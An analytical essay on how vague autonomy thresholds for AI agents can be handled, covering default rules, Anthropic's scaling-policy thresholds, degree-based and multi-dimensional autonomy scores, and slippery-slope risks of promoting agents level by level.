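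One attraction of a precautionary default is that it covers both kinds of doubt, so a company can act without first finding out which kind it has. But "sufficiently far below" the threshold is vague too. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below it but could not say the same of Opus 4. If it had built a hundred models between the two, each slightly more capable than the one before, it would have had trouble saying which was the last one far enough below.

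Doubt does not always trigger the default, either. In September 2026, under a rewritten policy, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 against a threshold called CB-2, which a model reaches if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model fell short, "with some uncertainty", and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable model. In 2025, doubt had led to stricter safeguards. Both decisions may be reasonable, since a company that reacted to any uncertainty would always have to use its strictest safeguards. But someone has to judge how much uncertainty is too much to rule out a danger.

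### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has also had to decide when AI is speeding up AI research enough to be dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that approach on 24 February 2026. By then, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, it had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and moved its notes on ASLs to an appendix. A later update clarified that Anthropic could still pause development when the policy did not require it.

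By August, Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting the new threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would at the baseline. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further. It is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" such a doubling.

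Its statements about this threshold changed considerably within a few months.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 1 September | System card for Mythos 5.1 | Effect on the pace of research "in line with current trends" |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus for investors | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
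| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

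METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August assessment with access to the unredacted report. It calculated from Anthropic's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

The number 2 is exact, so the doubt about a factor of 1.97 is about whether it was measured accurately. The factor depends heavily on the baseline, an estimate of how fast progress would have been without much help from AI. If progress is 19.7 points a year on some index and the baseline is 10, the factor is 1.97. If the baseline is really 9.8, the factor is 2.01 and the pace has more than doubled.

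Other parts of the threshold are vague. Even if everyone agreed that the pace had exactly doubled and that automation had caused 35 per cent of the increase, they could disagree about whether 35 per cent is a "substantial part".

If Anthropic had applied its 2025 default here, METR's view that a crossing was plausible would probably have been enough to count the threshold as met in the summer. A factor of 1.1 is surely "sufficiently far below" 2 and 1.97 hardly is, but it is hard to say where between them the default should begin.

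Letting Anthropic act on expectations serves a similar purpose to a default rule, because the evidence arrives late. The company acknowledged on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. But Anthropic can be more or less confident in an expectation, and its 10 November filing doesn't specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

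Deciding that the threshold was met did not settle how to respond either, and in November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". The policy includes plans to record critical AI development activity, strengthen security and test systematically whether models are safe. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

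Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current when the company last updated its policy page on 2 December. Anthropic also plans a framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### A procedure and a named decider

A defender of default rules can accept that "unclear" is vague and reply that this does little harm. People who have to act need a procedure that always ends in a decision, and they need to know who makes that decision, but neither requires a sharp concept.

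Law works this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that legal systems need someone with the authority to resolve disputes about vague language, whereas people can often manage without that elsewhere. In *Garner v Burr*, the appeal court's decision settled that the coop counted as a vehicle, whether or not the word had clearly applied before. If a magistrate then fined Burr five shillings, the bailiff would have to collect the money without reconsidering what a vehicle is.

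An organisation could adopt a similar procedure for the approval series. It might treat every version as autonomous unless three named assessors all sign a statement that it is clearly supervised. "Clearly" is still vague, but the result depends only on whether all three assessors sign.

The result may vary between occasions. Suppose each assessor decides independently and has a 95 per cent chance of signing for version 40, a 60 per cent chance for version 45 and a 20 per cent chance for version 50. All three then sign about 86 per cent of the time for version 40, 22 per cent for version 45 and less than 1 per cent for version 50. The procedure always gives an answer and rarely lets a doubtful version through, but two identical agents can still end up on different levels.

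Even a perfectly consistent judge would face a version of this problem, as with the row of defendants who have each waited slightly longer for trial. Endicott also imagines a million rave organisers on trial together, each of whom played music imperceptibly more quietly than the one before. If the judge convicts only in clear cases, the line between guilt and innocence moves towards the louder end but is no easier to justify.

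Endicott concludes that courts cannot always treat like cases alike, but that resolving disputes is an important duty in itself. The same is true of an organisation that classifies agents. It can promise developers a decision, but not that neighbouring versions on opposite sides of the line will always differ in a way that matters.

Sometimes a decision-maker can avoid judging which cases are clear by borrowing a precise line from elsewhere. Endicott's example is a by-law that requires cyclists to use lights "after dark". A magistrate might reasonably apply it at exactly the times when other laws require cars to use theirs. An organisation could likewise decide to treat every version from 40 upwards as autonomous. It would no longer need a default rule, but it would have to defend the number 40 on practical grounds.

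It also matters who decides. A court is not a party to the case, whereas an AI developer that classifies its own models has something to lose from a stricter classification. Anthropic's determination in November 2026 was cautious, but a developer under commercial pressure could use the same freedom to judge more of its cases to be clear. An outside reviewer can make this harder, as METR did by publishing the figure of 1.97. However, Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from revealing some of the forecasts for future models, so readers cannot fully check the reasons for the company's decision.

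## Would a continuous score or several separate scales do better than levels?

Default rules keep the levels and only determine where doubtful agents go. A designer could instead replace the levels with a score for each agent, such as 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Or the designer could separately score the different things people mean by "autonomy".

### Truth by degrees

Degree theories of truth are the philosophical counterpart to a single autonomy score. They allow a sentence to be true to any degree from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true), so "this agent is autonomous" might be true to degree 0.6.

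In the approval series, suppose "version n is autonomous" is completely false up to version 30, becomes truer by 0.02 with each later version, and is completely true from version 80. Version 60 is then autonomous to degree 0.6 and version 47 to degree 0.34. The degree to which a version is supervised is 1 minus the degree to which it is autonomous, so version 47 is supervised to degree 0.66.

The sorites also needs a rule for "if A, then B". On a rule that goes back to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, the conditional is completely true if B is at least as true as A. Otherwise it falls short of complete truth by the difference between them. With v(A) for the degree to which A is true:

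v(A → B) = min(1, 1 − v(A) + v(B))

In "if version 47 is supervised, then version 48 is supervised", the first part is true to degree 0.66 and the second to degree 0.64, so the whole conditional is true to degree 0.98. Every step in the series is at least that true, which explains why each looks safe. But each step can lose another 0.02. Starting from version 30, which is completely supervised, the argument guarantees a degree of only 0.8 after ten steps and 0 after fifty. The same happens in a finer series. With 1,001 versions, each step loses 0.002, and the guaranteed degree reaches 0 after 500 steps.

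The best-known recent defence of this approach is Nicholas Smith's book *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*. Fermüller (2010), in a review with the same title, explains that Smith replaces the tolerance principle with a weaker one called Closeness. Under Closeness, if two things are very similar in the respects that matter for a vague word, then the sentences applying the word to each are very similar in truth. Tolerance would require them to be *equally* true. Smith thinks that people who accept Closeness often behave as if they accepted tolerance, because the difference rarely matters over a single step.

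Smith also divides higher-order vagueness into two problems. The jolt problem is that a theory with only a few truth values has sudden jumps where the word seems to change gradually. The location problem is that nobody can say where the boundaries are. Degrees deal well with the jolt problem. A "partly supervised" level worth 0.5 would create two jumps of 0.5, whereas the approval series now has fifty jumps of 0.02. It is less clear that degrees help with the location problem.

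### Is 0.34 too exact?

Critics object that degrees are falsely precise. The philosopher Brian Weatherson, reviewing Rosanna Keefe's work on vagueness, thinks her objections to degree theories all reduce to this one. If there is no fact about whether "Kylie is happy" is true, there is no fact about whether it is true to degree 0.314 either. Similarly, nothing about version 47 seems to make 0.34 correct and 0.33 wrong. Degrees also create a new sharp line between version 79, which is autonomous to degree 0.98, and version 80, the first completely autonomous one.

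PhilArchive's *Citations of* *Vagueness by Numbers*, a list of responses to Keefe's 1998 article, summarises her further objection that once we have a number for someone's height, a second number for how tall they are has no separate purpose. Version 47 already has a number too, because it takes 47 per cent of its actions without approval. Degrees could add something by treating versions 80 and 100 alike, since both are clearly autonomous, but this depends on where the degrees start and stop rising, which nobody knows.

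Smith replies to the charge of false precision that many assignments of degrees are acceptable and none is uniquely correct. Suppose the degrees can start rising after any version from 25 to 35 and always take fifty steps to reach 1. Version 47 is then autonomous to degree 0.44 on one acceptable assignment, 0.24 on another, and degrees in between on the rest. This resembles the supervaluationists' range of admissible cut-offs, except that each assignment changes gradually.

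The reply still leaves a line between versions 84 and 85, because version 85 is completely autonomous on all of these assignments and version 84 is not. In *Nicholas JJ Smith*, another review of the book, Williams (2011) says that Smith denies that "acceptable" is vague but allows that it may have no settled boundary. For Smith, vagueness is gradual change, and the lack of a fact about where a boundary lies is a separate kind of unsettledness. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help an assessor who has to find the boundary.

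Another proposal on the PhilArchive list measures truth on an ordinal scale, where only the order of the degrees means anything. Version 48 would be more autonomous than version 47, but it would make no sense to ask by how much. An ordinal scale removes the false precision, but then we could no longer say that each step in the sorites loses only *a little* truth.

Degrees of truth also give odd results for compound sentences. On the usual rules, "A and B" is as true as the less true of its parts, so "Version 55 is autonomous and not autonomous" is true to degree 0.5. Williams finds it implausible that a contradiction could be half true, and recommends degrees based on supervaluationism instead. A sentence's degree could, for example, be the share of admissible cut-offs on which it is true. If the cut-offs run from 45 to 55, version 47 is autonomous on 3 of the 11, or to degree 0.27. The contradiction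 is true on none of them, so its degree is 0.

### Scoring an agent's code

An autonomy score can measure a property of an agent, as centimetres measure height, rather than how true it is that the agent is autonomous. Cihon and colleagues measure autonomy from an agent's code without running it, which is cheaper and safer than watching the agent work but can miss behaviour that appears only in use.

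They tested the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for connecting language models to tools and to one another. Three researchers scored each application on five attributes, with three levels per attribute. Two attributes concern impact: what actions the agent can take, and in what environment. The other three concern oversight: how the agents' interactions are organised, whether the agents consult a human, and how much of their activity a user can see.

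Many of the levels depend on a setting in the code. AutoGen lets a developer choose whether an agent asks for human input always, never, or only when it is about to finish. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy level on this attribute.

Levels defined by exact settings have exact cut-offs, but they can be very broad. An application gets the middle level for organisation if its developer limits interaction to any number of rounds above one, so a limit of two counts the same as a limit of a million. An agent set to ask for input after every step may still continue after a delay if it has an automatic reply, which gives its user something like the time-limited veto in Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

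The researchers' overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.64. It was 0.67 for how interactions are organised and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.47 for what users can see and 0.30 for actions. Actions were hard to score because developers can add their own tools, which a reader of the code may overlook. Visibility was hard to score partly because logs that help a developer find errors may mean little to an ordinary user, and it isn't obvious how informative they must be to count as showing the user what the agent is doing.

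### Measuring agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the source of the auto-approval figures above, covers agents in use. One of its measures is how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

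Time is continuous, but Anthropic calls it an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A model that produces text 2.5 times as fast could finish a 40-minute job in about 16 minutes and would appear less autonomous, even though nobody was supervising it more closely.

For the other main measure, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. Its model Claude scored each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Claude gave an action a low autonomy score if the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions and a high one if it seemed to be working independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores within each group.

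| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that a computer system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Anthropic could not tell which of these actions were real and which were simulated. Even so, autonomy alone seems to be a poor guide to risk. The agents that checked computer systems had the highest autonomy score of the four groups and the lowest risk score.

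The decimals look more exact than the method allows. Claude had no fixed criteria for each number and used its general judgment, so Anthropic treats the scores as better for comparing actions than for interpreting any single score. That is close to the ordinal view of truth, but averaging the scores also requires the steps between numbers to be equally large. Otherwise, it means nothing that scores of 2 and 8 have the same average as two scores of 5.

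Anthropic also found that more experienced users approved fewer actions in advance but interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Their agents were more autonomous if judged by approvals but less autonomous if judged by interruptions.

### A permission still needs a cut-off

With a continuous score, a permission still needs a cutoff, just as it did when each version had its own level. Suppose a company lets an agent work on its code only if the agent's autonomy score is below 6. If repeated assessments of the same agent vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, an agent whose average is 5.9 will score too high about 37 per cent of the time, however many decimal places the score has.

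A score works better where the response can also vary continuously. The company might have people review 59 per cent of an agent's actions if it scores 5.9 and 60 per cent if it scores 6.0. A dispute over 0.1 points would then affect whether people review one action in a hundred. The company might also set lower spending limits for agents with higher scores, although each purchase would still be either within the limit or over it.

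Some continuous scores depend on a yes-or-no decision. *Defining AI Agents* describes a common measure of how well an agent finds its way to a goal. Each successful attempt scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, and each failure scores 0, so an agent that travels 20 metres when 10 would do gets 0.5. But the researchers first have to decide how close to the goal counts as reaching it. An agent that stops a centimetre too far away gets 0, even if it took the same route.

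### How much should each attribute count?

A single autonomy score also has to combine different attributes. Cihon and colleagues do not add up their attribute levels, but two of their applications show what would happen if someone did. In this table, 1 is the least autonomous level and 3 the most.

| Attribute | GPT-Academic | AutoTx |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 3 | 2 |
| Environment | 3 | 2 |
| Organisation of interactions | 3 | 2 |
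| Human involvement | 1 | 3 |
| Visibility to the user | 2 | 2 |
| Total with equal weights | 12 | 11 |
| Total with human involvement counted twice | 13 | 14 |

GPT-Academic can do more than AutoTx, but it always consults its user and AutoTx never consults its own. GPT-Academic is more autonomous if everything is weighted equally, but AutoTx is if human involvement counts double. If human involvement has weight w and everything else has weight 1, the totals are 11 + w for GPT-Academic and 8 + 3w for AutoTx, so the order changes at w = 1.5.

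This can happen even if neither application is a borderline case on any attribute. We could know every setting and agree on every level and still not know which application is more autonomous, because the meaning of "autonomous" doesn't determine how much each attribute counts. Version 47 raises a different problem, since it differs from its neighbours in only one respect and we don't know how much of that is enough. Better measurement settles neither question, but people can often avoid the question about weights by keeping the scores separate.

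The same difficulty affects degrees of truth. Fermüller asks whether someone who learns that Peter is rather nice and rather small must judge one claim truer than the other or both equally true. On Smith's theory, which claim is truer can differ between acceptable assignments of degrees. Likewise, one can say that GPT-Academic is more autonomous on some reasonable weightings and less so on others, without choosing between the weightings.

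### Profiles instead of totals

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system a profile with four separate levels, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far the system acts without outside direction, and efficacy is how much it can affect its environment. Goal complexity depends on how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do.

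| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The language models are old, but the comparison still shows which rankings depend on weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 in every column and higher in three, so it ranks higher on any positive weighting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Waymo's car both rank above AlphaGo for the same reason. In the other three pairs, each system scores higher in at least one column, so the ranking depends on the weights. For example, Waymo's car totals 14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 with equal weights, but the totals are 18 and 19 if generality counts three times.

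With a profile, people don't have to argue about such totals. One person can call AlphaGo more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5, another can call AlphaGo less of an agent, and both can be right. An organisation can also set a separate limit for each dimension, such as allowing no agent to score above 3 for autonomy or efficacy, without deciding how to weigh one against the other.

Each scale still has boundaries, however. A system at autonomy level 3 performs "the majority of tasks" independently but relies on a human for "critical determinations". If each action of the coding agent counts as a task, "majority" gives an exact cut-off at version 51. "Critical" has borderline cases, as does "consequential" in Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles.

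Efficacy also contains a hidden weighting, because it combines the strength of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it acts in. A system with limited powers in the physical world and one with complete control of a simulation both get level 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that these weights may need adjusting. They also suggest measuring the strength of an agent's effects with a continuous score from 0 to 1, which they divide into bands at 0.33 and 0.67. In the physical world, a system that scores 0.66 would be at efficacy level 4 and one that scores 0.67 at level 5.

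Using several scales gives a system more chances to be borderline. Four scales with six levels each have 20 cut-offs, while one has 5. If a system has an independent 10 per cent chance of being borderline on each scale, it has a 34 per cent chance of being borderline on at least one (1 − 0.9⁴). Whether a borderline result matters depends on the scale and the decision based on it.

### Capability and permission

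Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil use only two scales in *Separating Capability from Permission*, each with five levels. One describes what an agent can do, and the other describes what the company allows it to do. Similarly, a junior employee may be able to sign a contract without having the authority to.

| Level | What the agent can do | What the company allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or do simple reasoning when called | Single tasks that a human starts |
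| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Advice only |
| 3 | Plan and carry out a task that a human defines | Action under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and carry out open-ended work towards a goal | Action towards a human's goal without step-by-step approval |
| 5 | Run whole operations and adapt | Decisions within policies that humans set in advance |

Reviewers assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest level the company could allow. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they move down until it is acceptable. If even level 1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the application. The allowed level is therefore at most the lower of the agent's capability level and the highest level at which the company accepts the risk.

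Zheng and colleagues chose five levels to distinguish agents that differ in important ways while keeping the scale simple enough for reviewers, who include lawyers and risk specialists as well as engineers. They report that five levels have worked in practice, but they did not test five against four or six. They say other organisations could merge the two lowest capability levels or add levels for agents that learn, and they refer readers who want finer distinctions to Sheridan and Verplank.

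Recognising an object on the road is perception, and judging whether it will hit the car is reasoning, but there is no clear line between the two. The scale sensibly puts both tasks at capability level 1, so nobody has to find that line. The line between levels 1 and 2 is harder to avoid. A program that forecasts a market from past prices alone is at level 1, and one that also analyses investors' mood and reasons about a company's business is at level 2. A program that adds a little of this analysis to its price data could be at either level.

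One of the company's own systems, which helps engineers review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year, seems to fall between two levels. Zheng and colleagues put it at capability level 3 "with emerging characteristics of C4", their name for capability level 4. On a single scale, that might have started an argument about a level 3.5. Here it doesn't affect what the system may do, because the company allows it only to give advice, at permission level 2. Mistakes with underground equipment are largely irreversible, and this limit means a person sees a wrong recommendation before anyone acts on it. The difference between capability levels 3 and 4 would matter only if the company were willing to accept the risk of level 4.

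Splitting the scale also helps with version 0 of the approval series, which was hard to place on Feng and colleagues' levels if it planned its own work. With separate scales for capability and permission, it is a capable agent with restricted permission. All 101 versions have the same capability, so any remaining dispute is about permission.

That dispute depends largely on what happens when version 47 makes a mistake. At permission level 3, an agent may act without approval if its actions are reversible or the company can limit the damage in some other way. Zheng and colleagues count a change to stored code as reversible and a command to a chemical plant as irreversible. Other mistakes fall between these two, taking an hour, a week or a year to undo, and no particular length of time makes an action irreversible.

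## Do more levels make a limit on autonomy easier or harder to hold?

Suppose a company rules that no coding agent may go beyond version 40 of the approval series, and everyone agrees which version each agent is. The developers can still ask the company to allow version 41 next month and version 42 the month after. Whether a finer scale would help the company refuse depends on how people respond to a long run of small requests. Philosophers and lawyers discuss this as a slippery slope, the worry that one acceptable step will lead to unacceptable ones.

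### Two objections to a slope

In *Which slopes are slippery?*, which dates from 1985, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1995) distinguishes two objections to a first step. In the horrible result argument, the objection is to what lies at the bottom of the slope. His example is research on spare embryos from in vitro fertilisation, which scientists may do only for a limited time. Opponents predict that the limit will keep getting longer until scientists experiment on developed embryos. In the arbitrary result argument, the objection is to the slope itself, because any stopping place would be arbitrary.

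A critic of version 10 could predict that a company that allows it will reach version 100 within two years, or argue that once the company allows version 10, it has no principled place to stop.

The second argument proves less than it seems to. Archard (2022), in *Genetic condition decision-making and slippery slopes*, quotes Williams's remark that indistinguishability is not transitive. Even if A can't be distinguished from B, or B from C, it may be possible to distinguish A from C. Versions 40 and 41 are hard to tell apart in practice, and so are 41 and 42, but version 40 takes 80 unapproved actions a day and version 90 takes 180. The company can have a good reason to stop somewhere between versions 40 and 90 without having a reason to stop at exactly 40.

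In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, LaFollette cites Williams and the legal scholar Frederick Schauer as replying that one can simply draw a line, but warns that people may slide past it anyway. Williams allowed for this by separating reasonable distinctions, which have a decent argument behind them, from effective ones, which people can defend in practice. An arbitrary line can therefore last if there is good reason to have one in roughly that place and people are willing to keep to it. The reasons for a limit near version 40 don't depend on how many levels the scale has, but people's willingness to keep to it might.

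### Arbitrary lines in the law

The law contains many bright-line rules, which depend on something easy to check, such as a speed or an age, so people can apply them without arguing about their purpose each time. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey of the debate, gives the example of a speed limit of 30 miles an hour. The exact number doesn't matter as long as it is roughly right, since a limit of 28 or 32 might save just as many lives. But drivers and the police need to have the same number in mind, which is a reason to choose one and keep it.

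A precise limit can stop a slide in individual decisions but still be difficult to leave in place. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman imagine a rule that lets courts execute murderers only if their IQ is 71 or higher. Judges could apply this rule without sliding to lower scores, because they would only have to read a number. But someone could ask the people who make the rule why a score of 70 should be any different. If they moved the line to 70, the same question would arise about 69.

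Rizzo and Whitman suggest treating the line as a presumption that one side must overcome with evidence. Suppose the law presumes that anyone with an IQ of 70 or less is intellectually disabled. A prosecutor who argues only that 70 is no different from 71 loses, because that argument supports calling the defendant disabled as much as calling the defendant normal. Likewise, if the company requires developers to prove that version 41 is safe, showing that it hardly differs from version 40 doesn't help their case.

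A presumption also allows exceptions without moving the line. The age of majority is 18 in much of the world, and in the United States someone younger can ask a court for emancipation in unusual circumstances. Rizzo and Whitman think such exceptions may make an arbitrary rule seem more legitimate, but they admit that people can still dispute where the presumption starts.

Embryo research also has a bright line, a limit of 14 days. Malik (2016), in *embryo research and human being*, quotes an article in Nature that describes this limit as a public policy tool, never meant to mark the point where embryos acquire moral status. Malik argues that any time limit will be arbitrary because human development has no sharp lines, and that advances in technology have made the old compromise unworkable. A limit is easy to keep while nobody can exceed it, so the company's limit of 40 would face its first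 serious test when the developers had an agent that seemed ready for version 80.

### How small promotions can wear down a limit

Suppose the company lets agents work only at certain evenly spaced versions from 0 to 100, called levels. The number of levels then determines how much a single promotion changes.

| Levels | Permitted versions | Unapproved actions added per day by one promotion | Promotions from 0 to 100 |
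|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 100 | 200 | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 | 50 | 4 |
| 11 | 0, 10, 20 and so on to 100 | 20 | 10 |

On a scale with two levels, one promotion covers the whole range of autonomy. With five levels it covers a quarter of the range, and with eleven a tenth. All three scales end at the same degree of autonomy, but people may not resist promotions equally on each.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, describes several ways in which one legal change can make the next more likely. One is small change tolerance, in which people accept a series of small changes although they would have opposed the same change all at once. They don't have to like the final result any more than they did before. In *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, an extract from the article, Volokh says this happens partly because people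 have little time for policy and prefer to spend it on a few big questions. When a change seems small, they tend to defer to institutions they usually trust. Journalists also pay less attention to small changes, particularly the sixth or seventh in a series.

Some campaigners have counted on this. Volokh quotes Barbara Fass, the mayor of Stockton, California, who supported a ban on assault weapons. She said the change had to come "one very small step at a time", so that by the time people had "woken up" it would have gone further than they wanted.

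The same could happen inside a company. The security team would probably hold a long meeting about a proposal to let an agent skip all 200 of its daily approvals, but might spend only a few minutes on a proposal to skip 20 more. Most people at that shorter meeting would defer to the developers, who know the agent best and most want it promoted. Anyone who objected might also look unreasonable. In *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*, Volokh notes that someone who fights hard over a minor change can seem a bit extreme to people who don't expect it to lead to anything else.

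Even careful reviewers can reach a clearly wrong decision through a series of small steps if they rely on precedent. Rizzo and Whitman arrange cases on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for some action and 0 the clearest case against it. Decision-makers treat two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. They take the action in a case at 0.95, then in one at 0.9 because it is similar, then at 0.85, and eventually at 0.1, where the action is clearly wrong. Each judgment of similarity is correct, and only someone who considers all the steps together can see the mistake.

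The number of levels can determine how far reviewers of this kind let an agent advance. Suppose they approve any promotion to a version fewer than 30 versions past the last one they approved. On the two-level scale, they refuse the only available promotion, and the agent stays at version 0. On the five-level and eleven-level scales, they approve every promotion, and the agent reaches version 100.

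There is some experimental evidence that people do reason this way. *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes a study by Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford in which people judged whether an area deserved the status of Outstanding Natural Beauty, based on how many animal species lived there. Some of those who had said no then learned that an area with a similar number of species had received the status, and a significant number of them changed their answer. According to the survey, moral decisions rarely come down to numbers like these. Decisions in the approval series do, so the result may apply better there. But a company that has written down a limit of 40 gives its reviewers a firmer guide than a similar case would.

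### How small promotions can protect a limit

A defender of finer levels can argue that having only two can give the company a strong motive to break its own limit. If it wants the speed of version 40, it must choose between version 100 and version 0, which may be too slow to be worth using. With five levels it can go to version 25, and with eleven it can go to version 40 exactly. If reviewers compare every request with the limit, the finest scale lets the company use all the autonomy it has decided to accept.

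Smaller steps also give the company time to react. If it needs seven working days to discover a fault, an agent at version 10 takes 140 unapproved actions before then, and an agent at version 100 takes 1,400. A mistaken promotion also does less damage when it covers fewer versions, as in the earlier calculation about safeguards.

A small promotion is also easier to reverse. When an agent moves from version 50 back to version 40, its users lose 20 unapproved actions a day. On the two-level scale, an agent at version 100 can only go back to version 0, and managers might tolerate many errors before accepting that.

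Each boundary can also have its own evidence requirement. The company might confirm a promotion only after the agent has taken 3,000 unapproved actions at the new level without a serious error. This would show with 95 per cent confidence that the serious error rate there is below about 1 in 1,000. The test takes 150 working days at version 10 and 15 at version 100. Climbing the whole scale would take 15 working days of testing with two levels, 125 with five and about 439 with eleven.

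Those 439 days make the finer scale attractive, but they are also a weakness. In *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, Volokh points out that an intermediate position may be hard to maintain if it is burdensome to administer. For example, the US Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity seemed difficult to apply. Similarly, a company that has to run ten long trials may start to shorten them, which would leave the finer scale with smaller steps but without the evidence meant to justify them.

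Small steps can still meet resistance. Volokh grants that supporters of higher taxes might find it easier to raise a rate from 20 to 40 per cent in one fight than in ten fights over 2 points each, if their opponents resist every increase. A security team that opposed every promotion on principle would get ten chances to object on the eleven-level scale, but only one on the two-level scale.

### Evidence from medicine

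People have tried to hold an intermediate position in some areas of law and medicine. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* reports that critics fault slippery slope arguments against embryo research for their lack of empirical evidence. There is more evidence about assisted dying. Opponents of assisted suicide, in which patients take a lethal drug themselves, often warn that it will lead to voluntary euthanasia, in which a doctor gives patients the drug at their request.

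Lewis (2007), in *The Empirical Slippery Slope from Voluntary to Non-Voluntary Euthanasia*, finds no move from assisted suicide to euthanasia in Dutch history. In studies of death certificates, assisted suicide accounted for 0.2 per cent of all Dutch deaths in 1990, 1995 and 2001. Voluntary euthanasia rose from 1.7 per cent to 2.4 and then 2.6, although interviews put it at 1.9, 2.3 and 2.2. Oregon had legalised only assisted suicide, and by 2007 it had shown no sign of moving on to euthanasia.

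Even if the larger Dutch rise is correct, it shows that a practice grew and doesn't by itself show that anyone moved a limit. The company should likewise distinguish greater use of autonomy from a change in its limit. If it had 10 agents at version 40 last year and has 50 at that version this year, it uses more autonomy in total but has kept its limit.

Oregon's experience suggests that people can keep to an intermediate level when something important changes at the line, but it is weak evidence that they would keep to one drawn at a convenient number. The line between assisted suicide and euthanasia depends on who performs the final act, so the two sides differ in kind, much as SAE Level 3 differs from Level 4. There is no comparable difference between versions 40 and 41.

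Lewis is more concerned with whether voluntary euthanasia leads doctors to end the lives of patients who have not asked for it. In 1997, the US Supreme Court cited possible abuses in the Netherlands when it upheld state bans on assisted suicide. Lewis objects that the court did not investigate whether abuse was more common there than in other countries, or whether regulation had anything to do with it. A company that sees more errors after moving an agent up a level needs a similar comparison, because the agent may also have received harder work that month.

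### When reviews are worth having

Both arguments about finer scales depend on how good the reviews are. Suppose the limit is 40, and the developers keep asking for promotions beyond it until a review stops them. To reach version 100, they need to pass one review beyond the limit on the scale with two levels, three with five levels (for versions 50, 75 and 100), and six with eleven. Suppose also that a review of the full jump from 0 to 100 has a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, and that the reviews are independent of one another.

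| Levels | Reviews beyond the limit | Chance of reaching version 100 if all reviews are equally strict | Chance if strictness shrinks with the size of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.1% | 47% |
| 11 | 6 | 0.0001% | 57% |

In the third column, every review has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the promotion, so more reviews make the limit far safer. In the last column, reviewers give a tenth as much attention to a step that is a tenth of the size, so each review on the finest scale has only a 9 per cent chance of stopping the promotion. Six of these reviews protect version 100 much less well than one review with a 90 per cent chance.

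To hold the limit as well as a scale with two levels, a scale with eleven needs each review to stop about 32 per cent of promotions beyond the limit, and a scale with five needs each review to stop about 54 per cent. Whether the finer scales do better therefore depends mainly on whether reviewers' attention falls more slowly than the size of the step. A fixed procedure can help, because if every promotion requires the same 3,000 error-free actions, the review does not get easier when the request is small.

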